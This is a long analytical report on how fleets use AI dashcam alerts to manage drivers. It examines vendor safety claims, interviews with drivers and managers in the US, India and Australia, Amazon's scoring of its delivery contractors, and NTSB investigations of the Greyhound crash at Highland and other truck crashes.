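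Filters can produce a similar fall. If the company with camera A switched on the cloud model from the earlier table in June, its alerts would drop from 2,000 a day to 523. The vendor could then report 74% fewer risky events after six months, even if nobody's driving had changed. The NIOSH trial avoided this problem by holding its thresholds constant, but a commercial dashboard has no such protection unless the customer asks for it.

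Customer surveys are even weaker evidence. In Motive's survey of 1,110 fleets, 53% said coaching had reduced accidents, according to Fleet Maintenance. But even if coaching had no effect and accidents varied at random, nearly half of the fleets would have had fewer than the year before, and managers who had just paid for a coaching programme might well credit it for the drop.

The largest claims are estimates of prevented accidents and losses, which cannot be counted directly. In FreightWaves' *Op-ed*, Motive wrote that its dashcam had prevented more than 170,000 accidents and saved an estimated 1,500 lives since 2021. To calculate the number of prevented accidents, the company has to estimate how many its customers would have had without the camera and subtract the number they did have. If it based that estimate on each customer's record before buying, regression to the mean would inflate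 the result. If it used other fleets, it would need to show that they had similar routes, vehicles and drivers. Nauto, which claims that its system can reduce collision losses by up to 80%, would need to explain its estimate in the same way and give the average reduction for all its customers.

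## Interviews and surveys of drivers, operators and managers

Researchers and journalists have asked drivers and managers why drivers don't always respond to safety alerts. A dashboard can show that a driver slowed down after three of the 20 alerts she had in a week, but not whether she disbelieved the other 17, failed to notice them or was running too late to slow down. Each of those problems has a different remedy. Most of these studies are small, and people with strong views were probably more likely to take part.

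### Managers at American trucking companies

A University of Arkansas team interviewed 25 managers about cameras, collision warnings, automatic braking and similar equipment in trucks, then checked its findings with some drivers. Hazarika, Scott and colleagues (2026) summarised the results for employers in *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?* and concluded that the same equipment could improve a driver's behaviour or make it worse, depending largely on how managers used it.

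Video helped most when it settled what had happened. Without a clip, a driver and supervisor discussing a near miss have only the driver's memory and the supervisor's suspicion to go on. Rajiv Sabherwal, one of the researchers, said a clip moves the conversation "from debate to diagnosis". Supply Chain Now's *When Safety Technologies Backfire and How Managers Can Prevent It*, written with the journal that published the study, reports that the more successful managers asked the driver to describe the event first, then played the clip and compared the two. A driver who speaks first can mention things the camera missed, such as a car that had been weaving behind the truck for the last mile.

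These managers also explained the equipment before anything went wrong, often with stories from their own fleet. One story was about a driver who had resisted a feature and later felt less tired with it, and another was about a medical emergency in which location data helped the company respond quickly. When a warning was wrong, the managers said so. Admitting a false alarm shows drivers that their manager won't automatically side with the machine.

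The managers also described drivers who ignored or disabled alerts, covered the inward-facing camera or overrode automatic features. Drivers did this more often when they found the system intrusive or when it often gave false alarms, and experienced drivers in particular felt that their judgement was being questioned. Other drivers relied on the equipment too much. They expected the truck to correct their mistakes, looked less far ahead and reacted more slowly to surprises. Some drivers also became numb to constant alerts (alert fatigue).

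A company could easily have all these problems at once, and fixing one may worsen another. When automatic braking rarely makes a mistake, drivers have less reason to switch it off, but they also have more reason to stop paying attention. A manager who sees only the number of alerts might not notice this inattention until the brake fails to engage.

Most of this evidence is managers' opinions about what drivers were thinking. A manager can see tape over a lens but has to guess whether the driver was protecting his privacy, hiding his phone or tired of false alarms. The managers were also likely to think that management matters, since it is their job. The researchers suggest that it matters more than the technology, but showing this would require comparing good and bad managers using the same cameras, and good and bad cameras under the same managers. The interviews are more useful for identifying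 things that go wrong and practices that are easy to try.

### Bus drivers in Hyderabad

Bus drivers in southern India said they ignored alerts for a reason that better software would not remove. In 2022 the state of Telangana launched a project that put forward-facing cameras in buses to warn drivers of likely collisions and lane drift. About 250 drivers shared the 100 equipped buses. For *Building AI and Human Capital for Road Safety*, Dedhia, Tomar and colleagues interviewed around 32 drivers, toured two depots and rode on five trips. They did not explain how they chose the drivers. A research centre involved in the project funded the study and employed one of the researchers.

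Ordinary dense traffic caused many of the alerts. A driver named Mohammed said he could not leave even a one-foot gap at a red light because someone would move into it, so he pulled up close to the vehicle in front, and the buzzer sounded before the bus had stopped. Vehicles also set it off by overtaking from the side and squeezing in ahead. A driver who drops back in response to an alert can trigger another, because the gap gives a motorcycle room to move in.

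Drivers ignored other alerts because of the timetable. A driver with four years' experience said a new rule required buses to pause for two seconds at every stop, even with nobody waiting. Drivers fell behind, and sometimes ignored the buzzer because they did not have time to slow down. Braking and pulling away add more to the delay than the pause itself. If each unnecessary stop adds 20 seconds in all, 30 of them put the bus ten minutes behind.

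This second driver may have believed the buzzer and kept going because his employer had given him two instructions that he could not follow together, not because he had alert fatigue. A longer timetable would help only him, and software that ignored slow queues at red lights would help only Mohammed, whose buzzer sounds at every junction. A depot could find out which problem was more common by adding ten minutes to the timetable on some routes and leaving the cameras unchanged. If drivers on those routes began to slow down after alerts, the schedule had been the main obstacle.

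The project also ranked drivers by their number of alerts and gave small gifts to those who did well. Most drivers took little interest in the ranking, and Dedhia and colleagues thought nobody followed up seriously with those at the bottom. Drivers had good reason to doubt that the ranking measured skill. Someone on a crowded city route will have more alerts than an equally careful driver on an open road, and many drivers had decades of experience that the ranking didn't account for.

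Even so, the drivers overwhelmingly agreed that the alerts had prevented accidents. One credited the system with saving a cow and another with saving a pedestrian. These stories are hard to count as evidence, because a driver who brakes just after an alert can't know whether he would have braked anyway. The drivers also asked for cameras with a wider view and for more than two seconds' warning. A driver can want both earlier warnings of real danger and fewer buzzes at red lights.

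One man, who had driven for ten years, wanted the system to record more. He had to pay for damage to another vehicle after, he said, the brakes on his bus failed, and he asked whether the alert data could prove that the bus was at fault. A record showing that he pressed the brake pedal in time and the bus did not slow would have supported him. Drivers benefit in the same way from dashcam clips that clear them after a crash. In both cases, the driver must be able to obtain the record.

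### How Amazon scored its contractors' drivers

The effect of camera events on pay is best documented in Amazon's American delivery vans. Small companies called Delivery Service Partners employ the drivers and work to Amazon's rules. In 2021, Amazon announced that it would install Netradyne cameras in its branded vans, and it expected to have them in nearly every van by April 2023. The main early account is Vice's *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (2021). Its reporter interviewed six drivers in several states and the owner of a delivery company in Washington state, and obtained internal documents that explain the scoring.

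Seven people's accounts can't show how often the cameras were wrong, and a journalist looking for complaints will tend to find people who have them. The documents are better evidence because they show what counted against a delivery company, whether or not its drivers complained.

| Measure | What counted as an event | Level for the top rating |
|---|---|---|
| Following distance | A gap of 0.6 seconds or less | 5 or fewer per 100 trips |
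| Distraction | Looking down, looking at a phone or talking on one | Fewer than 5 per 100 routes |
| Signs and signals | Not stopping fully at a stop sign, an illegal U-turn, or running a red light, which counted as ten events | 50 or fewer per 100 trips |

At five events per 100 trips, a driver who makes one trip a day, five days a week, could have one following-distance event every four weeks. At 30 miles an hour, a gap of 0.6 seconds is about eight metres. The definition in the document has no minimum duration, so a car that cut in and then accelerated away could apparently use up the driver's allowance for the month. A driver in Los Angeles said that cars cut him off every time he needed to turn right, and that he then got a camera alert to keep a safe distance.

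Each week, Amazon rated drivers from "fantastic" down to "poor" and combined the ratings into a scorecard for their delivery company. Safety and compliance made up 40% of the company's score. One owner said a "fantastic" rating brought an extra 15 cents per package, which would be $3,000 a week for a company delivering 20,000 packages. Di Stefano's *Amazon Installed Cameras to Track Drivers. New Documents Reveal How They Work* also reports, citing confidential documents, that the camera data could affect contractors' profits.

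Some owners then set stricter rules for their drivers than Amazon had set for the owners. In messages that a driver posted online, one owner complained of having just watched about 12 videos of someone without a seat belt, at a cost of several thousand dollars. The owner wrote that from then on, any driver with even one camera event would lose the bonus, although Amazon's own limits allowed for a few mistakes by the driver or the camera.

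### Which detections drivers disputed

Some of the errors drivers described were plain false alarms. A driver in Oklahoma said the camera mistook yield signs for stop signs and had reported a stop sign on a dirt road that had none. Better recognition software could fix these errors.

When a car cut in, the camera measured the gap correctly but attributed it to the wrong driver. To assign fault fairly, the software would have to work out which vehicle had closed the gap. It would also have to distinguish mirror checks from distraction. A former driver in Alabama said the camera recorded a distraction when he turned his face to a mirror before changing lanes, which careful drivers do more often than careless ones.

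The complaint about stop signs is weaker. At junctions where a bush or tree blocked the view, drivers stopped beyond the sign, where they could see, and the camera recorded a violation. Several began to stop twice, once at the sign and again further on. They resented the lost time, but stopping twice at a blind junction is arguably safer, so the camera may have improved their driving.

Drivers did not say that the seat-belt alerts were wrong. They get in and out of the van dozens of times in one neighbourhood, and buckling up each time slows them down and makes their delivery quota harder to meet. As with the late bus in Hyderabad, the alerts were correct, but time pressure made them hard to obey.

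### Appeals and covered cameras

Amazon had an online portal where delivery companies could dispute an event. Its spokesperson, Alexandra Miller, told Vice that Amazon employees reviewed every appealed event by hand so that mistakes did not affect drivers or their companies. Four drivers and the Washington owner said appeals were impossible in most circumstances. The Los Angeles driver said his company had emailed Amazon to ask for the images behind drivers' events and received no answer.

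Both accounts could be true, because the portal was for the delivery company, not the driver. The Oklahoma driver said that an event at his firm led to an angry phone call, and that managers would not consider an appeal unless he already had clear evidence. The clip was the best evidence, and the company controlled his access to it. The Washington owner thought appeals were futile because of the number of events, the time needed to review them and the small chance of success.

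The scoring gave owners more reason to appeal when their company was just over the limit. A company with 30 drivers might make 150 trips a week, which allows it seven following-distance events. If it had nine, overturning two could save a bonus worth thousands of dollars. If it had 20, overturning two would make no difference to the company, though it might matter a great deal to the two drivers. An appeal process that served drivers would let them see the clip and dispute it themselves, whatever the company's total.

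A driver in Kentucky said that most of his colleagues covered their cameras with stickers because the cameras pinged all day, and that managers had a "don't ask, don't tell" policy. The news outlet had earlier reported that some delivery companies encouraged drivers to switch off a separate safety app to meet their quotas. Supervisors at these firms had also stopped overseeing the system, because accurate records would have lost them money or time.

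### Amazon's safety figures

Miller said that accidents had fallen by 48% since the cameras arrived. Miller also reported falls of 77% in stop-sign and signal violations, 75% in distracted driving, 60% in driving without a seat belt and 50% in following too closely. Amazon used the 48% figure again when it introduced the cameras in Britain. In 2023, it reported a 35% fall in accident rates across its network since the rollout began. It gave no crash counts, mileage or comparison group for either of these American accident figures.

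The first sites may have had unusually bad records or unusually keen managers, which would explain the lower figure for the whole network. Even a 35% reduction would be valuable if the cameras caused it. The drops in recorded behaviour are less convincing, because stickers over the lens would also cause them.

In Britain, Amazon reported 27% fewer collisions in March 2024 than in March 2023 among delivery companies using the cameras, and presented the fall as following the technology's introduction. But the figure counts collisions that the cameras detected, so at least some vans must have had cameras in both months, and the figure does not compare vans before and after installation. The weather, the number of vans or the share with working cameras could also have differed between the two months.

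More recently, Amazon said that speeding, distraction and similar behaviours had fallen by 32% in a year, according to FreightWaves' *Amazon invests in more driver training, tech and pay*. Over the same period it was expanding a training academy where, by late 2025, more than 140,000 drivers had practised on simulators and learned to spot hazards. The fall could have come from the training, the cameras or both.

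### What had changed by 2026

Amazon's 2026 safety update describes a gentler process. Cameras give drivers feedback on the road, drivers then receive tips at delivery stops, and the delivery company hears about the behaviour only if it persists. This would let drivers correct a habit before their employer gets involved, and keep some one-off errors from reaching the supervisor. The update does not cover how a driver can dispute a detection, or whether events still affect bonuses.

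Ratings of individual drivers also appear in thousands of pages of company records that Bloomberg Businessweek obtained through freedom of information requests. In *What Trump Delivered for Amazon*, Eidelson (2026) reported that Amazon used red to mark places where it thought drivers had lingered too long, and showed each owner which employees it rated worst. The records came from a labour case and may not match current practice in every detail. Amazon replied that the owners decide whom to hire and how to run their businesses, and that its contract standards are common in the delivery industry.

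In the labour case, drivers in Palmdale, California, were trying to establish that Amazon and the delivery company jointly employed them. In April 2026, the government moved to end the case on terms favourable to Amazon, according to an article excerpted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Amazon's Pay to Play* (2026). If the drivers had won, they could have bargained directly with Amazon, which wrote the scorecard. As things stand, drivers who think the thresholds are unfair have to complain to the delivery company, which didn't set them.

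Long-haul trucking companies that share limited collision data from an approved dashcam can earn an extra one to four cents from Amazon per collision-free mile, according to Netradyne (2026), which supplies cameras for the scheme. Amazon says that after a disqualifying collision, a company's mileage count returns to zero and its extra payment returns to two cents per mile. A company that had reached four cents would lose up to $10,000 over the next 500,000 miles.

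A false stop-sign event costs nothing under this scheme, so drivers have less to argue about. But collisions are rare and partly a matter of luck, so a company with dangerous drivers could collect the full payment for a year while a careful one lost it after a single collision. Coaching on the recorded events would still be necessary, and it might go better if no money depended on each clip.

### Delivery and warehouse workers compared

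*Amazon Drives Low Wages* (Schneider, Weil and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger survey to compare monitoring at Amazon with monitoring at its competitors UPS and FedEx. It analyses answers from 9,180 workers at the three companies between 2020 and 2024. The Shift Project, a research group at Harvard, recruited them through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and offered entry into a draw for a $500 gift card. One question was how much their employer used technology to monitor the quality of their work.

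| Group | Workers surveyed | Answered "a great deal" |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon drivers | 279 | about 75% |
| Amazon warehouse workers | 2,704 | about 65% |
| UPS drivers | 1,659 | about 60% |
| UPS warehouse workers | 1,669 | about 30% |
| FedEx drivers | 1,359 | about 55% |
| FedEx warehouse workers | 1,510 | about 45% |

About 60% of both Amazon groups said their workplace had a leaderboard, and a similar share got feedback on their speed from a device at least once a week. At FedEx, each figure was about 30%. Many Amazon workers therefore get prompts to work faster from one system and prompts to take more care from another. If only the first system affects their upcoming shifts, they will probably pay more attention to it.

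The researchers are openly critical of Amazon's employment model, and two of them have held senior posts at the US Department of Labor. Social media advertisements may also attract unhappy workers, although that should affect the results for all three companies. The Amazon driver group is small, with a margin of error of about six percentage points from sampling alone. It includes freelance drivers who use their own cars, which do not have the van cameras. The survey questions were about monitoring in general, so the answers can't show how anyone responded to a collision warning.

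Job tenure may affect whether drivers use an appeal process. In the survey, 46% of Amazon's drivers had been in the job for less than a year, compared with 2% at UPS. Drivers who expect to leave soon have little reason to spend time contesting a stop-sign event. New drivers also have no long record to offset a bad week.

Some warehouse workers want more alerts. More than 200,000 Amazon employees used the company's suggestion tool in 2025, according to Amazon, which credits them with prompting it to work with equipment makers on sensors, flashing lights and vibrating alerts that warn people when forklifts are near. Amazon chose this example for a favourable report, but people on foot could plausibly want warnings that forklift operators find tiresome, because they face greater harm in a collision and the operators have to listen to the alarm all day. A warehouse deciding whether to install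 such alarms would get a misleading answer if it surveyed only one group.

Amazon's new feature for rating managers' replies to suggestions could also help with alerts. If operators report that an alarm keeps sounding for no reason at the end of one aisle and get no reply, they will probably stop reporting it. A site manager could use a record of response times to check whether supervisors were answering reports promptly.

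### Australian drivers who liked the monitoring

Many truck drivers speak well of cameras and electronic records. Casey and colleagues recruited 36 Australian drivers and eight managers through transport companies, a union, other industry bodies and podcasts. Of the 44, 28 spoke positively about electronic monitoring as a way to reduce fatigue, because managers could watch for fatigue in real time and support the driver. Nobody raised privacy concerns about monitoring by employers.

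One driver liked that the records could "hold the company to account". A manager who pressed drivers to skip their rest would be more likely to get caught. Vendors seldom advertise this benefit to drivers, which depends on the company being unable to edit or delete the records.

The same group was much less happy with cameras run by the authorities. Twenty-three objected to a network of roadside cameras that record when a truck passes, which officials can use to prosecute drivers for breaking rest rules. Some said tired drivers kept driving to get past a camera before stopping. In their view, the employer's device helped them rest, while the roadside camera could lead to a fine as large as a week's pay.

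The contrast with Amazon's drivers suggests that people object less to being recorded than to being punished without a chance to explain. The samples may also explain part of the difference. Large transport companies helped recruit the Australians, and a driver who hated the company's cameras might not have answered its text message.

Drivers who think well of a fatigue camera can still lose pay by obeying it. Two-thirds of the Australian drivers were paid by the kilometre or the trip. "If the truck's not moving, you're not earning money," one said. A manager said that drivers who feared for their jobs would come to work tired and put everyone at risk. After a fatigue alert, such a driver may also tell the dispatcher that he feels fine.

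### Electronic logbooks and crash records

American truckers faced a similar conflict when the government required most of them to replace paper logbooks with electronic ones. The sociologist Karen Levy, who spent years interviewing truckers for her book *Data Driven* (2022), argued that the devices enforced limits on drivers' hours without changing the reasons drivers broke them, such as pay by the mile and long unpaid waits at loading docks. Her work is mainly about logbooks and company tracking, but the argument also applies to fatigue cameras, because an alarm doesn't reduce the pay a tired driver loses by stopping.

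One of the Australian drivers loved his electronic diary but said, "The only trouble is you can't cheat it." With a paper book, he would drive to his destination and adjust the times afterwards. His account is credible because he was admitting to something that reflected badly on him. From it, one would expect electronic logs to reduce violations of the hours rules, and perhaps crashes.

According to Walton College, the University of Arkansas business school, a study of official records found that small trucking companies in the United States broke the hours limits less often after the electronic logging rule, compared with a control group of large companies. Crash rates did not fall, and the roads may even have become less safe.

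Truckers can't tell from personal experience whether a safety device prevents crashes, because that takes records from thousands of vehicles. At the rate in the two-carrier coaching study, about three collisions per million miles, someone who drives 100,000 miles a year would have one collision roughly every three years. If a device cut that risk by a fifth, the driver would have one about every four years, and the difference would feel like luck. But often only drivers can explain why they ignored an alarm, covered a lens or kept going past a rest stop.

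## Crash investigations: warnings that nobody acted on

Crash investigators can obtain a driver's phone records, hotel bookings and personnel file, and compare them with what the company says it does. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency, determines the probable cause of serious transport accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. Its report *Collision of Motorcoach with Combination Vehicles Parked Along Exit Ramp* (2025) is the fullest public account of a company that collected camera warnings and did little with them.

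### A night bus on Interstate 70

At 1:48 a.m. on 12 July 2023, a Greyhound bus travelling from Indianapolis to St Louis left the interstate at a rest area near Highland, Illinois, where it had no scheduled stop. The interstate curved left, but the bus went straight on, up the exit ramp and onto the ramp's shoulder at about 60 miles an hour, and hit three parked trucks. The driver steered left just before the first impact, and investigators found no sign that he braked. Three of the 20 passengers died and seven had serious injuries.

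The driver declined to be interviewed, so NTSB reconstructed his day from other records. He had used his phone at 9:39 the morning before the crash, and investigators estimated that he had been awake for about 17 hours when it happened. He went on duty at 12:51 p.m., drove to Indianapolis and had a four-and-a-half-hour layover. Greyhound would have paid for a hotel room, but he did not check in, and he made calls near the beginning and end of the layover. On five consecutive days in June, his shifts had started at about 3 a.m., 4:30 p.m., 10:30 a.m., 9 a.m. and 11 a.m., with a second shift at 10 p.m. on the last day. His hours on the night of the crash were legal, so software that checked only his hours would not have flagged a violation.

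Several passengers had noticed the bus drifting. One said that the rumble strips, grooves in the shoulder that shake a vehicle when it leaves its lane, had woken him four or five times. Another said the drifting began about an hour into the trip. He woke again ten minutes before the crash and fastened his seat belt because the driving frightened him.

### What the cameras had recorded

The bus had a Lytx system with one camera facing the road and another facing the driver. Greyhound had installed such systems across its fleet between 2013 and 2015. They could detect speeding, hard braking, close following, missed stops, phone use and unfastened seat belts. They could also sound an alert in the cab and send managers a 20-second clip. Greyhound chose the thresholds and gave each kind of event a severity score from 0 to 10.

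In the year before the crash, the system recorded 71 events for this driver.

| Kind of event | Number | Severity score |
|---|---|---|
| Following too closely | 25 | 4 or 5 |
| Not stopping, or not stopping fully, at a sign or light | 20 | 3 or 5 |
| Speeding | 13 | 5 or 10 |
| Blocked camera lens | 4 | 0 |
| Phone or other device | 3 | 0 or 3 |
| Late braking | 2 | 4 or 5 |
| Collision or near collision | 2 | 0 |
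| Lane departure | 1 | 3 |
| Late departure | 1 | 3 |

None of these was a fatigue event. Drowsiness or a glance at a phone might have caused the lane departure. The scores add up to 311 points. Close following, missed stops and speeding account for 293 of them, and the lane departure for three. A manager who went by the points would have talked to the driver about his speed and following distance before asking about his sleep. The blocked lenses scored no points, although a company memo had warned drivers that they could be disciplined for blocking the camera.

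### Whether an alert was possible that night

The NTSB could not establish whether any alarm sounded. The crash damaged the recorder, and the Illinois State Police sent it to a laboratory at Lytx, its vendor, before federal investigators reached the scene. The investigators therefore depended on Lytx's examination of its own product, which recovered location data up to 1:46 a.m. but no video or sound.

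Greyhound told investigators that the system could detect when a bus weaved or crossed lane markings. But the company had no policy for collecting such data, and the system may not have been set up to respond to it. The investigators found no evidence that the system had recorded the drifting that passengers described. The simplest explanation is that Greyhound was not using the feature, but this cannot be confirmed because the video was lost.

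A warning in the last few seconds would probably have come too late. No painted line crosses the entrance to the ramp, and the bus covered the 350 feet from there to the crash in about four seconds. NTSB therefore thought a lane-departure prevention system would most likely not have kept the bus off the ramp. However, one passenger remembered the tyres running over rumble strips as the bus approached the exit. Those strips end 560 feet before the crash site, more than six seconds away at that speed, so an immediate alarm might have given an attentive driver time to steer back.

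The earlier drifting left much more time to intervene. If it began an hour into the trip, a dispatcher had more than two hours to phone the driver and order him to stop. An alarm that only the driver could hear might have achieved little, because rumble strips had already shaken the bus several times, and each time he had steered back and kept driving. Greyhound would have needed both a system that reported the drifting and someone on duty at midnight with the authority to stop him from driving.

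The passengers could also have raised the alarm. The NTSB recommended that Greyhound's safety briefings tell passengers how to handle urgent concerns on board, including by calling 911. These briefings cost almost nothing and do not depend on a camera.

### Where the information stopped

The company and the police had recorded several signs of trouble, but in different places.

| Record | What it contained | What happened to it |
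|---|---|---|
| Camera system | 71 events in a year | Greyhound could produce no reprimand for any of them |
| Company ranking, May 2023 | The driver was among the 20 worst scorers of 1,054 | He continued to drive |
| Paper files at bus terminals | 13 written violations from 2019 to 2021, nine for speeding | Managers elsewhere had to request copies |
| Official personnel form | Three entries, from 2018 and early 2019 | Nobody added the later violations |
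| Police report on a 2018 crash | The same driver was tired and going too fast when his bus hit a truck | Greyhound said it reprimanded him but could not find the letter |
| Hotel logs | One stay in Indianapolis in a year | No policy required drivers to use the rooms |

Several terminal managers wrote the reprimands. Some of the letters warned that further violations could lead to dismissal, but the driver kept speeding and kept receiving assignments. Lockridge (2025), in *Driver Monitoring Tech Won’t Prevent Crashes Without Fleet Oversight*, emphasised the mismatch between the 13 paper reprimands and the three official entries. A manager who looked only at the official form would have seen no recorded problem since early 2019.

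Greyhound told the NTSB that paper records had gone missing when terminals moved in February 2021 under new ownership. That loss cannot explain the lack of reprimands for events in 2022 and 2023. The date is also odd, because Flix, Greyhound's German owner, did not buy the company until October 2021. The investigators did not determine whether managers had disciplined the driver and lost the paperwork, or had done nothing.

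Greyhound's own ranking listed the driver as high-risk two months before the crash. The investigators' conclusion that Greyhound had "missed the opportunity to identify" him as a high-risk driver therefore understates what the company knew. Greyhound had no rule for what a manager should do about the 20 drivers on the list, such as speaking to each one within a week and checking their shifts.

Some of the most relevant information was available without a camera. Greyhound reserved hotel rooms for layovers, so a clerk who compared the hotel logs with the roster could have seen that this driver almost never used his room in Indianapolis. He might have been resting somewhere else, but a manager would have had a reason to ask him.

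Federal oversight did not reveal the problem either. On 9 June 2023, five weeks before the crash, FMCSA gave Greyhound the highest safety rating, "satisfactory". The review measured compliance with federal rules, and Greyhound was complying with them.

A supervisor could have acted on Greyhound's ranking without knowing that a death would follow. The same was true of the override log before the 2017 coal-mine death.

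### The probable cause and the recommendations

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the bus leaving the travel lanes and entering the shoulder of the exit ramp because the driver was fatigued. His irregular work-rest schedule and long time awake contributed to his fatigue. Greyhound's failure to mitigate his "recurring unsafe driving behaviors" also contributed to the crash, as did the three trucks, which had parked illegally because the area regularly ran short of truck parking. Some passengers' injuries were worse because they were not wearing seat belts.

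The cameras appear in a separate finding, that Greyhound was not using them to their full potential for discipline, fatigue detection or live alerts.

The link between the 71 events and the crash is indirect. The bus was travelling below the 70-mile-an-hour limit, and neither close following nor a missed stop sign played any part. If Greyhound had suspended this driver, his replacement would have had the same evening layover, at an hour when most people find it hard to sleep, and perhaps an equally irregular roster. Acting on the events could still have prevented the crash by putting a better-rested driver at the wheel, or by starting a conversation that turned to sleep and shifts.

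The NTSB supported its case for coaching by citing a 52.2% fall in events reported by Hickman and Hanowski, but that figure came from the carrier that did almost none of the coaching. The NIOSH trial is better evidence for coaching.

Greyhound received six recommendations. The one on monitoring is to include camera events in the company's safety and disciplinary policies. These policies should cover how to detect and prevent fatigued driving, how many serious violations are allowed in a set period, and coaching and discipline up to dismissal. The other five are for a fatigue management programme, more regular schedules, electronic personnel files, reviews of new safety technology after it is introduced, and passenger briefings before every departure.

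If the same policy covers fatigue and dismissal, drivers who fear for their jobs may hide their fatigue. Greyhound could count speeding and phone use towards discipline, but respond to fatigue alerts with rest and a roster review, and punish only drivers who refuse to stop.

NTSB also asked FMCSA to encourage bus companies to review their safety processes when they change owners or adopt new technology. It repeated an earlier request for guidance on using video to coach drivers, and downgraded its assessment of FMCSA's response to "unacceptable" because of the delay. It again recommended adding fatigue protections to the hours rules for bus drivers who work at night, though FMCSA had indicated in September 2024 that it did not plan to do so.

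On 11 June 2025, NTSB (2025) wrote to Greyhound and FMCSA, asking them to report within 90 days what they had done or intended to do. Greyhound's history suggests that a statement of intent should not be enough. After a 1998 crash in which a tired Greyhound driver also hit parked trucks, NTSB recommended more regular schedules, and in 2008 it accepted that the company had complied. After a 2016 crash, it recommended accessible driver records and a policy for repeated unsafe driving. It later accepted Greyhound's response to both recommendations, although the company had only planned to add personnel records to its new electronic system.

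Thomas Chapman, a member of the board, wrote after the Highland crash that Greyhound "has reverted to its previous flawed approach". A better test of compliance would be to ask the company each year for its 20 worst scorers and a dated record of what managers did about each one.

### A good score in Virginia

NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between Combination Vehicle and Medium-Size Bus* (2024) describes a crash earlier than Highland that shows why it can fail when managers pay attention only to scores. At 1:36 a.m. on 16 December 2022, a truck operated by Triton Logistics ran into the back of a party bus near Williamsburg, Virginia. The truck was doing about 65 miles an hour and the bus 20 to 25. Three people on the bus died.

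The truck had a Samsara camera facing the road but none facing the driver. Samsara emailed Triton about speeding, missed signs and harsh driving, and three staff members decided whether to coach or discipline the driver. This driver had triggered two alerts since joining the company, one for harsh braking and one for close following, and Triton had warned him about both. His safety score was better than the average driver's.

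He had also been on duty for about 75 hours in seven days. In the three minutes before the crash, the truck crossed the line onto the shoulder nine times. The camera filmed this, but Triton did not mention lane drifting when it described the alerts it received. Cruise control kept the speed steady, and the driver never braked. A system designed to detect harsh driving may pick up very little from a tired driver on an empty road, so his good score was not evidence that he was fit to drive.

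Triton's staff had also created false co-driver accounts in the electronic logs, according to the NTSB. Drivers said that when they ran out of legal hours, they phoned the company and someone logged them in under another account so they could keep driving. Triton's managers denied knowing about this. The drivers' pay depended on the miles they drove, which gave them a reason to go along with it.

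The NTSB recommended that Triton proactively use inward- and forward-facing video to coach drivers. An inward-facing camera might well have recorded closed eyes or a nodding head, but any fatigue alert would have gone to a company whose staff were helping drivers exceed their driving-hour limits. A better camera would help little at such a company unless someone with no stake in the delivery also received the alerts.

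FMCSA later found violations of the hours rules and gave Triton a "conditional" rating, meaning its safety controls were inadequate. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the company was also fined and that victims' families had sued.

### No monitoring in Ohio

Four months after Highland, a truck without a driver monitoring system caused a worse crash near Etna, Ohio. NTSB's *Multivehicle Collision and Postcrash Fire on Interstate 70* (2025) reports that the truck drove into slow traffic at 72 miles an hour on 14 November 2023. The collision and fire killed six people, including three passengers on a coach chartered by a school district.

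The investigators attributed the crash to the driver's inattention but could not determine why the driver was inattentive. They listed poor management of the traffic queue and the lack of a driver monitoring system as contributing factors. The NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle standards, require driver monitoring systems in all commercial vehicles over 10,000 pounds. The systems would have to detect inattention and use more than one kind of signal to return the driver's attention to the road.

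Whether an alarm would have prevented this crash depends partly on what the driver was doing. A camera can detect a driver looking down at a phone but may not detect one who is facing the road and thinking about something else.

The camera's alarm threshold also matters. A van ahead of the truck changed lanes about seven seconds before the crash. Assume that the driver looked away at that moment, the queue was moving at 9 miles an hour, he would have taken 1.5 seconds to react to an alarm, and the truck could slow by 5 metres per second every second. A two-second threshold would then have given him enough time to avoid the queue, but with a four-second threshold the truck would still have hit it at about 52 miles an hour.

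The recommendation to NHTSA would go further than Greyhound did, because it requires a live alert as well as a camera. But if a driver ignored repeated alerts, as the Highland driver ignored the rumble strips, the recommendation alone would not ensure that anyone outside the cab responded.

### The crashes that nobody investigates

Investigations are useful for showing how a failure happened and where a company's practice differs from its policy. Before the Highland crash, Greyhound had told the NTSB that it used camera events in its driver evaluations, and it would probably have given the same answer to a survey. Investigators found otherwise when they asked for one driver's file.

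Investigators see an unusual selection of cases. *Multivehicle collision and post-crash fire on Interstate 70* (2025), a summary of the Etna case for emergency responders, puts the number of crashes at about six million a year and lists the criteria NTSB uses to choose among them, including the extent of the damage and whether the case might lead to safety recommendations. Investigators also don't see cases where someone prevented a crash by acting on a warning, such as when a dispatcher phones a tired driver, who then stops and sleeps.

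Crash investigations leave out drivers who were flagged but did not crash, and without those cases nobody can calculate how often acting on a warning helps. For example, if cameras flag 1,000 drivers as high-risk and 13 of them later crash, investigators might find that supervisors had acted on the warnings in seven cases and ignored them in six. They would still need to know how many of the other 987 drivers' warnings supervisors had acted on.

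| | Supervisor acted | Supervisor did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 7 | 6 |
| Flagged drivers, company A | 700 | 300 |
| Crash rate, company A | 1% | 2% |
| Flagged drivers, company B | 540 | 460 |
| Crash rate, company B | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The 13 crash files would look the same at company A, where drivers crashed half as often if their supervisors acted on warnings, and at company B, where acting made no difference. Even company A's figures would not prove that acting on warnings prevented crashes, because supervisors might have spoken mainly to the drivers who were easiest to help.

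Hindsight also makes warning signs look more obvious. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, called the Highland crash "as tragic as it was preventable". Her colleague Michael Graham said the driver's schedule sounded like "an accident waiting to happen", as Lockridge reported. In May 2023, however, Greyhound's managers had the names of 20 drivers and no way of knowing which of them, if any, would have a fatal crash.

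Suppose a company with 1,054 drivers has one fatal fatigue crash a year, and each of its 20 worst-scoring drivers is ten times as likely to cause it as each of the rest. Each of the 20 would still have less than a 1% chance of causing a fatal fatigue crash in a given year. In about five years out of six, the crash would involve a driver outside the 20. Replacing all 20 with ordinary drivers would prevent roughly one fatal crash every seven years. The real risks could be higher or lower. The NTSB did not report what happened to the other 19 drivers on Greyhound's list.

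This makes Greyhound's failure to predict the crash more understandable, but does not excuse the company's inaction. Talking to 20 drivers and checking their shifts would have taken a few days. It would have been worthwhile even if none of them was going to crash, because following too closely and running stop signs are dangerous.

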